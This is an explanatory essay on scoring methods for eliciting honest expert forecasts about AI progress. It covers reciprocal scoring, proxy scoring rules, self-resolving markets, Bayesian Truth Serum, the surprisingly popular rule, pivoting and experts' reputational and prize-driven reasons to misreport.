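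After the tournament, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. As reasons, seven people said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively wrong, four said the other team might be biased, and three said they had information the other team lacked. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they show that some forecasters did not always report what they believed, which is a risk in theory too.

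### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring alongside questions that take decades to resolve. Whenever organisers ask for a forecast of a distant event, they would also ask forecasters to predict the other team's median. Forecasters would get feedback almost at once, while the original question would stay open until its outcome was known. Karger and his colleagues call scores based on other people's judgements a "silver standard". They would trust such scores only where the scores prove to reduce noise or bias, or to predict measurable outcomes.

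FRI used the method that year in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that because no one could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, most of the money went to persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of smaller disasters on the way to extinction, and correct predictions of other participants' guesses.

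By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

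These figures show a weakness of reciprocal scoring on the subject LEAP studies. Suppose a participant in 2022 had good reasons to expect that gold medal. If organisers had offered her a prize for matching the superforecasters, her best answer would have been 2.3%, which would have hidden what she knew. Experts would have been a better target, though still a poor one.

Choosing a better reference team isn't easy, because the method assumes that a forecaster's record shows whose judgement to trust. In this tournament, FRI found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their forecasts of long-run risks. A good record on next year's questions may therefore be a poor reason to use someone's forecasts about 2050 as the standard.

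### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

*Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) establishes how good a substitute for the outcome has to be when forecasts are scored against an estimate of the event's probability. This estimate, called a proxy, might be an average of many people's forecasts. Under the paper's quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the proxy, so a forecaster does best by reporting the mean of what she expects the proxy to be. The rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that this mean equals the event's true probability. For a forecaster deciding what to report, that is the probability she believes.

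An unbiased proxy only has to be right on average. If the expert from earlier, who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, thinks the proxy is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, she should still report 20%, even though the proxy will never be 20%. The actual outcome is also an unbiased proxy, since she gives it a 20% chance of being 1 and an 80% chance of being 0.

But if she thinks the other forecasters are too excited about AI and their average will be around 35%, she can expect to score best by reporting 35%. The condition has to hold from her point of view, and it fails when she expects the crowd to disagree with her. An expert with an unusual opinion may be wrong, but the organisers can't find out if their scoring rewards her for hiding it.

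Witkowski and colleagues tested a proxy on a year of geopolitical forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, with 426 forecasters and 98 questions. They took the average forecast and pushed it away from 50%, because people who reach the same conclusion from different evidence should be more confident together than each is alone. Their formula turns an average of 70% into 84% and an average of 20% into 6%. That adjustment goes too far if everyone reached 20% by reading the same reports, and an expert who knew about the adjustment would have a reason to report 6% instead of 20%.

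They then compared pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. They estimated that scoring 30 questions on the proxy would identify the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% using 30 real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy was slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because one yes/no result is a noisy measure of skill. This is encouraging for a panel that wants to know early whom to trust. However, the comparison didn't test honesty, because the researchers calculated the proxy scores from forecasts that people had already made. Witkowski and colleagues left the effect on incentives to future work and warned that once forecasters' own answers determine the proxy, dishonest answers can also become stable.

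### Scoring against a later forecaster

A forecaster who is scored against a colleague's report has a reason to shift her answer toward what they both knew at the start. Suppose everyone initially gives rapid progress a 50% chance, and each expert then receives a private clue that is right 80% of the time. One expert's clue points to rapid progress, so she raises her estimate to 80%. Her colleague has a separate clue, and the chance that it agrees with hers is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If he is honest, he will report 80% if his clue agrees with hers and 20% if it doesn't. On average, she expects him to report 0.68 × 80 + 0.32 × 20, or about 61%, and giving that answer maximizes her expected score under a quadratic or logarithmic rule.

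The gap between 80% and 61% exists because her colleague doesn't know about her clue. If he saw her report and believed it, she would expect his opinion to average exactly 80%. He might end up more or less confident than she is, but she can't predict which. But she could then exaggerate to mislead him. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows that she may gain by doing so, because two confident forecasts that roughly agree can earn more than two uncertain ones that agree exactly.

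Their solution is to score her against someone much later in the queue. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. The organisers pay everyone else for how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, using the final forecast *r* in place of the outcome. A forecaster who changes the probability from *q* to *q*′ earns

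*r* × log(*q*′/*q*) + (1 − *r*) × log((1 − *q*′)/(1 − *q*))

Using natural logarithms, if she raises the forecast from 20% to 30% and the final forecast is 40%, she earns 0.08. If the final forecast is 20%, she loses 0.03. If she repeats the previous forecast, she earns nothing.

By the time the market closes, many other people have added their own evidence, so her report can't mislead the final forecaster by much. The final forecast becomes a reasonable substitute for the truth, and she does best by reporting her belief. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a stable strategy if everybody else is honest too. Other strategies are also stable. For example, if all the forecasters give the same number whatever they believe, nobody gains by giving a different one, but they all earn zero because nobody improves on the previous forecast.

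The number of later forecasters needed depends heavily on how good their evidence is. Suppose the organisers want an expert's expectation of the final forecast to stay within one percentage point of her own belief, whatever she reports. By Srinivasan and colleagues' formula, 21 later forecasters are enough if each brings a clue that is right 80% of the time, but the number rises to 149 if the clues are right only 60% of the time.

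Those clues must also be independent once the true answer is given, and all the forecasters must have started from the same beliefs. AI experts read many of the same papers and follow the same benchmarks, so the hundredth expert may add very little to the first 99. They also start from different views of how technology develops. Srinivasan and colleagues support their design with proofs but report no experiments, which they describe as the most important next step.

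### The beauty contest

John Maynard Keynes described the danger in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). He compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win tries to predict what the average reader will expect the average reader to choose, instead of picking the faces she finds prettiest or even those she thinks most people find prettiest.

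The expert with the 80% clue has the same problem. She reports 61% because she expects her colleague to be honest. But he can do the same calculation, so he will report 61% or 39% instead of 80% or 20%, and her best answer falls to 54%. If he expects that too, it falls to 51%. Each further round of reasoning brings them closer to 50%, which is what they both believed before either had a clue. If they both reach 50%, their answers agree, but the organiser learns nothing from their evidence.

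Real experts probably won't go through every round, and most also care about being right. The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin studied people with mixed motives of this kind in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, everybody wants to be close to the truth and also close to what the others do. Each person has one private piece of evidence and one public piece that everyone sees. Let *m* be the weight on matching the others, from 0 to 1. The best report is then

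(1 − *m*) × (her estimate of the truth) + *m* × (her estimate of the average report)

If the two pieces of evidence are equally precise, her estimate of the truth is halfway between them. Now suppose everyone else puts a weight *w* on private evidence and 1 − *w* on the public piece. In a large group the errors in the private evidence cancel out, so she expects the average report to be *w* times her estimate of the truth plus 1 − *w* times the public figure. Her private evidence therefore enters her own report with a weight of (1 − *m*)/2 + *mw*/2. In equilibrium she uses the same weight as everyone else, so this must equal *w*, which gives

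*w* = (1 − *m*)/(2 − *m*)

Suppose a large panel predicts the year AI will reach some milestone, using private and public evidence that each have a typical error of six years.

| Weight on matching others | Weight on private evidence | Typical distance of a panellist from the panel's average | Typical error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3 years | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 2 years | 4 years |
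| 0.8 | 1/6 | 1 year | 5 years |

The more the panellists care about matching one another, the closer together their answers are and the further their average is from the truth. A reader who sees only the answers would trust the panel in the bottom row most, although it is the least accurate. Morris and Shin also showed that better public information can make people's decisions worse when they care a lot about matching and already have good private evidence, because they rely on the public information too much.

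Karger and colleagues defend reciprocal scoring with almost the same model, but their forecasters report honestly because they have no public evidence or shared starting belief, so they can coordinate only on their private evidence. In the same model, a bigger prize makes forecasters work harder, but once there is a public number, it also makes them lean toward that number. If a forecaster cares as much about the prize as about the truth, *m* is 0.5, and if she cares four times as much about the prize, *m* is 0.8. The extra effort may still outweigh this lean if it makes her private evidence much more precise, but the organisers can't assume it will.

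Many AI forecasts are public. In 2025, for example, FRI published a panel's forecast of a vote, which was 23%. An expert who had to match a similar panel's forecast of the same vote could enter 23% without thinking about AI.

### Predicting a forecast or predicting a verdict

In 2025, LEAP also asked experts to predict other experts, but the prediction was about how those experts will vote at the end of 2030, when they will know what happened. This makes the question less vulnerable to the beauty contest than one about what the panel thinks today.

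Suppose an independent judge will decide in 2030 whether progress was rapid, and the expert who believes there is an 80% chance that it will be expects the judge to be right 90% of the time either way. She should predict a "rapid" verdict with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. This differs from her belief, but further rounds of reasoning don't pull it toward 50%, because the judge will be assessing AI in 2030 rather than guessing what she said.

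| What she has to predict | Her best answer if she believes 80% |
|---|---|
| The outcome | 80% |
| The verdict of a judge who is right 90% of the time | 74% |
| The present forecast of an honest colleague with one clue of his own | 61% |
| The present forecast of a colleague who is also trying to match her | Toward 50% |

Suppose the whole panel wrongly assumes that AI progress will slow down. An expert who goes along with the assumption does well when she is scored on the panel's present median, but badly when she is scored on its judgment in 2030, after it has seen progress continue. Scoring on the later judgment therefore gives an expert who disagrees with her colleagues today a reason to say so, as long as she expects the evidence to change their minds.

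As with the majority question, her answer equals her belief only if she trusts the judge completely; otherwise the organisers need to know what errors she expects the judge to make. The judges must also give their own opinions. If FRI paid the panellists of 2030 for agreeing with the majority, they would be in the same beauty contest, each guessing what the others were about to say.

A self-resolving market falls between these cases. Its final forecaster has seen more evidence than the earlier ones, but the market can close before anyone knows what happened. If all the evidence so far is misleading, the final forecast will be wrong, and the organisers will pay people for moving toward it.

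A present forecast reveals her belief only if she expects the reference forecasters' average to equal her own probability. She has good reason to expect this if they already know what she knows, have further evidence, and report honestly. Karger and colleagues' two experiments didn't test this directly, because they didn't control or record what each participant knew. A better test would give participants private clues of known strength, as in the example above. The researchers would then know that a participant should believe 80%, and could see whether she reports 80%, 61% or something close to 50%.

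Results so far come from people predicting forecasts that others made at about the same time, so predictions of later verdicts need their own test. An early test will come from the 2022 tournament, which asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%. These forecasts depend on beliefs about both AI and Bostrom's standards, but the forecasters can't make the answer come true by agreeing with one another.

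## What is gained by asking for an expert's own answer and a prediction of the others' answers?

When organisers ask an expert for both her own answer and a prediction of her colleagues' answers, they record her opinion and can use the prediction to reward her for giving that opinion honestly. They can also use the whole panel's predictions to look for cases in which a minority knows more than the majority.

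Drazen Prelec, a professor of management and economics at MIT, introduced the reward, called Bayesian Truth Serum, in *Science* in 2004. It suits questions about things nobody else can check, such as a person's opinions, tastes and private behaviour, or what an expert currently believes about AI.

### The two scores

Suppose organisers ask each expert on a panel which scenario is most likely by 2030 and what percentage of the panel will choose each one. Slow gets 25% of the answers, moderate 45% and rapid 30%. For simplicity, suppose every expert predicted 25%, 55% and 20%.

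The truth serum gives each expert an information score for her own answer and a prediction score for her prediction. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, define the information score of an answer as

log(share of the panel that chose it / average prediction of that share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms of the predictions.

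| Scenario | Share that chose it | Predicted share | Information score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 25% | 0 | −0.03 |
| Moderate | 45% | 55% | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| Rapid | 30% | 20% | +0.41 | +0.37 |

An answer scores well if it is more common than the panel predicted, even if few people give it. Experts who chose "rapid" score highest here, although "moderate" was the most popular answer.

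The last column includes the prediction score. For each scenario, the organisers multiply the actual share by the logarithm of her predicted share divided by the actual one, and then add up the results:

0.25 × log(25/25) + 0.45 × log(55/45) + 0.30 × log(20/30) = −0.03

A perfect prediction scores zero and any other prediction scores less. This is a form of the logarithmic score, so an expert does best by predicting what she really expects. If the prediction score and the information score have equal weight, the panel's totals add up to zero, and the organisers can add a flat fee so that few people lose money. They must also forbid predictions of 0%, because a single one would make the geometric mean zero and the information score infinite.

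### Why an expert expects her own view to score best

If "rapid" earns the highest reward, every expert would like to say "rapid". But each expert has to answer before anyone knows the totals, so she must guess which answer will be more common than the panel predicted. Her best guess is her own opinion, because of how people estimate the opinions of others.

In 1977, the psychologists Ross, Greene and House asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing expected more of their fellow students to agree than unwilling students did. Psychologists first treated this as a bias and called it false consensus. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population. An expert who believes progress will be rapid has some reason to, and her colleagues may have come across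 the same reason.

Experts with different opinions should therefore make different predictions. The table below splits the panel by the scenario each expert chose. The predictions still average about 25%, 55% and 20%.

| Her own view | Her prediction (slow / moderate / rapid) | Expected score if she answers "slow" | "moderate" | "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 32 / 51 / 17 | **+0.23** | −0.08 | −0.08 |
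| Moderate | 23 / 60 / 17 | −0.07 | **+0.07** | −0.08 |
| Rapid | 22 / 50 / 28 | −0.10 | −0.10 | **+0.36** |

Take the expert in the bottom row. She expects 28% of the panel to choose rapid. She also knows that colleagues who disagree with her will predict only 17%, so she expects the panel's average prediction to be just under 20%. From her point of view, the panel is about to underestimate how many people share her opinion, and giving that opinion earns her an expected +0.36. (The calculation treats the shares she predicts as certain, which simplifies Prelec's proof but leads to the same choice.)

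The same reasoning applies to the other two groups, including the experts who chose "slow" and know they are in a minority. If the organisers instead paid people for giving the most common answer, all three groups would say "moderate", because they all expect it to be the most common.

The truth serum rewards experts for honestly choosing one option, which gives less information than a probability. An expert who gives moderate progress a 45% chance and rapid progress 40% will choose moderate, and her answer won't show how close the two were. The 30% in the example is therefore the share of experts who think rapid progress is the most likely scenario, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 30% chance of rapid progress. Organisers who want probabilities could offer ranges as the options, such as "below 10%", "10% to 30%" and "above 30%". They would also have to ask experts to predict their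 colleagues' current answers, not a vote in 2030.

### The answer that is more popular than predicted

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two answers to decide which option is right. Its example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is a large historic city, and they expect almost everybody to agree. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and realise that most people will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a lot of yes votes. The actual number is lower than the average prediction, which makes "no", the correct answer, surprisingly popular.

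To see why this might work in general, suppose people know that 90% would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% if it were not. They don't know which is true, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The actual vote is 60% yes, below almost everyone's prediction. A majority vote can't distinguish the two cases, because yes wins in both.

In the panel, rapid gets 10 percentage points more of the vote than predicted, moderate gets 10 points less, and slow gets the predicted share. The rule therefore selects rapid, even though moderate has 50% more votes. The reasoning would be that experts choose moderate for reasons everybody knows, such as the slow spread of earlier technologies, and that everybody considered those reasons when predicting the vote. The experts who chose rapid may know something more. If they include employees of AI companies who have used unreleased models,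 the rule brings out the kind of private knowledge that reciprocal scoring encourages people to leave out.

With only two options, comparing votes with predictions is enough. With three or more, several options can beat their predictions at once, so Prelec and colleagues use a fuller formula that also depends on who made each prediction. For each scenario, the organisers take the experts who chose it and divide their prediction for every scenario by the prediction that supporters of that other scenario made for theirs. They add up these ratios and multiply the sum by the share of votes. For rapid, the earlier table gives

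0.30 × (22/17 + 50/17 + 28/28) = 1.57

The result for slow is 1.00 and for moderate 0.81, so rapid wins again. The proof assumes that the experts who choose a scenario give it a higher probability than the other experts do.

Prelec and colleagues tested the simple rule on 490 questions with two possible answers each. They asked students at MIT and Princeton about state capitals, online workers about general knowledge, and 25 dermatologists whether photographed skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and MIT students judged whether 90 modern artworks were worth more than $30,000. Overall, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions for which people also gave their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

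The gain was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The choice of questions also helped the rule, which can correct fewer errors when the majority is usually right. The items about capitals always named a state's largest city, which invites the Philadelphia mistake, and Prelec and colleagues selected the general-knowledge items so that the majority in a pilot was wrong about half the time.

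The art prices are the closest comparison to AI forecasts, because respondents had to use judgement and knew that expensive works are rare. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each person had sensibly allowed for the rarity of expensive art, and the majority vote counted this once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule removed the bias by in effect lowering the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%. The combined forecasts of experts who all start from the view that dramatic technological change is rare may need a similar correction.

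But the artworks already had prices and the lesions already had biopsy results, whereas no evidence available in 2026 can settle what AI will do in 2030. The panel's shared evidence may also be misleading. Prelec and colleagues suggest wording such questions as "given current evidence", so that the rule's answer is about what the evidence supports. A single question also can't show whether the rule works. In their simulations with ideal respondents, a study with 50 questions and 30 people detected a significant advantage over majority voting only about 40% of the time.

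Announcing that the rule will be used also gives experts a way to manipulate it. A supporter of rapid progress can make her scenario look surprisingly popular by predicting very few votes for it. The prediction score discourages this. If she thinks the true shares will be those in the example, predicting 25%, 70% and 5% instead of 25%, 55% and 20% raises her expected penalty from 0.03 to 0.34.

### Moving the average away from the prediction

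*Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (Palley and Soll, 2019) proposes a related method, pivoting, for numerical answers such as a year or a growth rate. Each expert gives her own estimate and guesses the average of the others' estimates. The organisers then use the difference between the average estimate and the average guess to correct for evidence that everyone shares.

As in Morris and Shin's model, averaging cancels most of the errors in private evidence but not those in shared evidence. Suppose each expert gives her private evidence a weight of *w* and the shared evidence a weight of 1 − *w*. Let *S* be the figure that the shared evidence suggests and *T* the truth. In a large panel the average estimate is

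*F* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wT*

An expert who guesses the others' average knows the shared figure but not their private evidence. Her best guess about that evidence is her own estimate of the truth, so the average guess is

*G* = (1 − *w*)*S* + *wF*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *F* − *G* = *w*(*T* − *F*), and therefore

*T* = *F* + (*F* − *G*)/*w*

The truth lies beyond the average estimate, *F*, on the side away from the average that people predicted, *G*. The organisers don't know *w*, but it can't be more than 1, so they should move the average by at least *F* − *G*. Minimal pivoting moves it by exactly that much and reports 2*F* − *G*.

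The running example shows the effect if its figures are average probabilities instead of votes. The experts' average probabilities are 25% for slow progress, 45% for moderate and 30% for rapid. On average, they expect their colleagues' averages to be 25%, 55% and 20%, in the same order. Minimal pivoting changes the panel's forecast to 25%, 35% and 40%. If shared and private evidence deserve equal weight, *w* is 0.5, which doubles the correction and makes the forecast 25%, 25% and 50%.

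That is a big change to base on people's guesses about one another. The derivation also suits a measurable quantity better than the probability of a single event, and it can produce impossible numbers. For example, an average answer of 10% with an expected average of 25% would become −5%.

Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* tests minimal pivoting in one study that controlled what information people had and two that used real-world forecasts. Minimal pivoting could do significantly better than the plain average. In the controlled study, people estimated how often a biased coin would come up heads. Palley and Soll report that pivoting helped most when the true figure was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. A panel that considers rapid progress very unlikely would be in the range where pivoting helps least. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024)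 argues for a larger correction than the minimal one, so anyone using the method still has to choose how much to correct.

### Experts from rival schools

All these methods depend on why experts disagree. Prelec's proof assumes that they start from the same beliefs and update them correctly on different private evidence. It also assumes that the others answer honestly and that the panel is too large for one person's answer to affect the share of experts giving each answer. Panel size is probably the least serious of these problems. The scoring advantage of one answer over the other barely changed as Weaver and Prelec's samples grew from 10 to 36 people.

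The assumption that experts start with the same beliefs is much harder to accept for AI. Some economists expect every technology to run into bottlenecks, some engineers expect progress in computing to continue, and the two groups can read the same paper and still disagree as much as before. A panel might have 70 experts from the first group and 30 from the second, all with the same evidence. The 70 talk mainly to one another and predict that 10% of the panel will choose rapid, while the 30 predict 43%. The average prediction is 20%, so if all 30 choose rapid, it is surprisingly popular by 10 points, as in the example. This happens only because the 70 underestimated how many of their colleagues disagree with them, not because anyone had private evidence.

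Organisers who looked only at the totals couldn't tell this case from one with a well-informed minority. Comparing the predictions of each scenario's supporters would give them a better chance. Predictions of 10% and 43% suggest two groups that know little about each other, whereas those in the earlier table were closer, at 17% and 28%.

An expert can also have a reason to lie when her field is split into rival schools. Suppose she believes in rapid progress but thinks that media coverage has led everyone else to overestimate how many experts agree with her. She expects 20% of experts to answer "rapid" and the average prediction for that answer to be 30%. For "moderate", she expects 55% and an average prediction of 45%. Her expected score is then −0.41 if she answers "rapid" and +0.20 if she answers "moderate", so the truth serum rewards her for hiding her opinion. An expert can easily hold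 this view of her profession.

### Peer prediction and the answer everyone agrees on

Organisers can reward honest answers without asking for predictions if they already know how opinions are related. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) presents such a method, called peer prediction, designed for people who rate products and sellers. Each rater reports only her own opinion. The organisers work out what someone with that opinion should expect another rater to say, then use a proper scoring rule to compare this prediction with that rater's actual report.

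In the running example, an expert who says "rapid" would in effect be predicting that a randomly chosen colleague has a 22% chance of saying "slow", 50% of saying "moderate" and 28% of saying "rapid". If she does expect this and her colleagues are honest, her expected logarithmic score is −1.04 for saying "rapid", −1.07 for "moderate" and −1.08 for "slow", so the honest answer scores best by a small margin.

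But if every expert says "moderate" regardless of what they believe, each scores log(0.60), or −0.51, because the organisers assume that a believer in moderate progress gives a 60% chance to a colleague saying the same. An expert who said "rapid" instead would score log(0.50), or −0.69. No expert gains by being the only honest one, and they all score higher than they would if the whole panel told the truth. This is an uninformative equilibrium, a stable pattern of answers that reveals nothing about what the experts believe.

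With the truth serum, organisers don't need to know in advance how the experts' opinions are related, because the experts' predictions supply that information. When its two scores are weighted equally, the panel's total score is always zero, so the experts can't all do better by agreeing on one answer. They could still agree on one anyway, because honesty is only one of several equilibria.

Other designs address the problem by using many questions. Organisers pay two people based on how often their answers to the same question agree, minus how often their answers to different questions agree. If everyone always says "moderate", both rates are 100% and the payment is zero. This works well when people rate hundreds of similar products, but it is harder to use with a panel that gets a handful of very different questions about AI each month. Later versions of the truth serum work with small groups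 and relax the assumption of shared beliefs, but they too depend on other people answering honestly.

### Do people respond to the payment or to the promise?

Few respondents will work out the logarithms, so the truth serum might succeed only because organisers tell people that honesty pays. Weaver and Prelec tested its effects in five experiments. In the first four, people said which items on a list they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so claiming to recognise one of those was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness.

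In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that an MIT professor's scoring method rewarded honesty, and that the top-scoring third would win $25. In the comparison group, a random third won $25. Some people in each group also received 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In the second experiment, the researchers raised this bonus to 25 cents and, after each item, showed people in the truth-serum groups what each of the two possible answers paid.

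| Items recognised | No added incentive | Truth serum | Bonus for recognising | Truth serum and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (133 people), real items | 58% | 57% | 71% | 57% |
| Experiment 1, invented items | 20% | 14% | 42% | 14% |
| Experiment 2 (117 people), real items | 58% | 54% | 77% | 56% |
| Experiment 2, invented items | 24% | 13% | 55% | 16% |

The truth serum reduced false claims in both experiments and cancelled most of the effect of the bonus. People in the first experiment didn't see any scores until the end, so they must have been responding to the promise alone. Those in the second had both the promise and the payments. In the group that also received the bonus, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items, which suggests that people were learning from the payments.

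In the third experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the promise. They told 27 people only that they would earn money based on their own answers and those of earlier participants, without explaining the scoring or asking anyone to be honest. Across the whole survey, these people claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, while those who had also heard the promise claimed to recognise 13%. But they made fewer false claims as the survey went on. Over the last 15 items, they made fewer than either of the no-bonus groups in the second experiment, although the difference was statistically significant only against the group without the truth serum.

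So people respond to the incentive itself, but they need time to discover it, while the promise works at once. The sample was small, and the payments came from a fixed table based on the previous experiment. The experiment therefore tested whether people can learn from such payments, not whether a panel that was not told about the incentive would learn to answer honestly. None of the experiments included people who heard the promise but received payments unrelated to it, so they don't show how much the promise can do alone.

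An AI panel would have to rely mostly on the promise. The participants in the third experiment had seen 45 payments before they reached the last 15 items. LEAP experts would need about eight surveys to receive that much feedback.

The first experiment also shows that the formula can reward exaggeration when other respondents aren't honest. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had the bonus but not the truth serum. In that group, claiming to recognise an invented item would have earned +0.23 on average, and denying it only +0.08, because exaggeration was more common than the group predicted.

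The two remaining experiments compared the truth serum with other ways of getting honest answers. Among 70 people who received a bonus for each item they recognised, those with the truth serum claimed to recognise 21% of the invented items, compared with 52% for those who had signed an oath to tell the truth. In the last experiment, 114 people voted on whether to give $4 each to a US arts agency. Support was 44% when the vote was real, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical and used the truth serum. Weaver and Prelec note that Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in 2010, when the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but eliminated it only if people had seen a demonstration first.

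Experts have more at stake when their answers concern their own profession. A team that included Prelec e-mailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States to ask whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay people for their scores. Instead, they promised one group that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, and gave them a link to the article in *Science*. They told the comparison group only that they would make a donation.

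| Practice | Admitted it, comparison group | Admitted it, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped collecting data early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Reported an unexpected finding as predicted from the start | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Reported only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Left some of a study's conditions out of the paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Falsified data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

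Only the increases in the first two rows were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing ten practices. Nobody knows the true rates, so the survey can't prove that the additional admissions were honest, but psychologists have little reason to confess to something they didn't do. The respondents never saw their scores, so this effect, too, came from the promise. The effect tended to be larger for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, although that pattern was weaker without the question about falsified data. If the same holds for forecasts, the truth serum will change the answers of experts who have a reason to hide their views and make little difference to the rest.

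## What reasons do experts have to misreport?

AI experts' reasons to hide what they expect are less obvious than psychologists' reasons to hide bad research practices. An AI expert may want to look well informed, win a prize, climb a leaderboard, influence policy, or turn out to have been right. These motives bias answers in different directions, so organisers can't correct for them all by adding or subtracting a few points.

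### Looking well informed

Keynes observed that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained why a manager might copy other managers and ignore her own information. Good managers tend to notice the same things, so agreeing with the others makes her look capable, and if they are all wrong, they share the blame.

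An expert can have a similar reason to stay near the common view even if she speaks first. Suppose everyone initially gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Half of all experts then receive a private clue that is right 80% of the time, and the other half receive one that is right 50% of the time. She doesn't know which kind of expert she is. Her clue points to rapid progress, which raises her estimate to 32%.

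The expert's audience assumes that she will announce whatever her clue suggests. They will put the chance that she is a good expert at 62% if she turns out to be right and 29% if she turns out to be wrong.

| What she announces | Chance that she is right | Chance she expects them to give to her being good |
|---|---|---|
| "Rapid" | 32% | 39% |
| "Not rapid" | 68% | 51% |

She protects her reputation by saying "not rapid" and withholding her clue. If everyone had started at 50%, the same clue would have raised her estimate to 65%, and an honest answer would have been better for her reputation. Experts with this motive therefore hide the most evidence when they already agree. An audience that understands the motive won't be misled by her answer but won't learn much from it.

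Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested this kind of situation in a laboratory. Evaluators judged how well informed people were by comparing their reports with the truth. As the example predicts, people reported more honestly when there was more uncertainty. They were also more honest when the evaluators assumed that everyone told the truth. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how strongly AI experts feel the same pressure.

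Reputation can also push experts away from the consensus. An unknown researcher gains little attention by being one of 200 people who give rapid progress a 20% chance, but she could become famous for saying 90% if it happens. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) covers both herding and exaggeration in a single framework. The experts' answers may therefore be too close together or too far apart, and organisers can't tell which from the answers alone.

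Both pressures weaken if the audience doesn't know who gave which answer. Some evidence for this comes from the US Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. In a small field, though, colleagues may recognise an expert from her written reasons. Anonymity also denies her public credit for a good forecast, but organisers can still score her privately.

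In the Delphi method, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers over one or more further rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two. That is good evidence that the method improves accuracy, but it doesn't show that the final answers are honest. An expert who moves toward the group's answer may have learned something, or she may just want to fit in. Organisers can at least publish the first-round answers next to the final ones.

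### Winning a prize

Suppose an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance is competing with a rival who will report 10%, and the one with the better quadratic score wins a single prize. If she honestly reports 20%, she wins only if progress is rapid, which she thinks has a 20% chance of happening. If she reports 5%, she wins if progress is not rapid, so she raises her chance to 80%. The quadratic score is still proper, but the prize gives her a reason to try to beat her rival rather than maximize her expected score.

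Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give a similar example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* and cite a 2007 analysis by Lichtendahl and Winkler of two forecasters who care about both their scores and coming first. Such forecasters typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. With many competitors, a forecaster's best answer also depends on what the others report. If all the others report probabilities near zero, a high forecast that wins one time in five may be her best chance of coming first.

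Some people do compete this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

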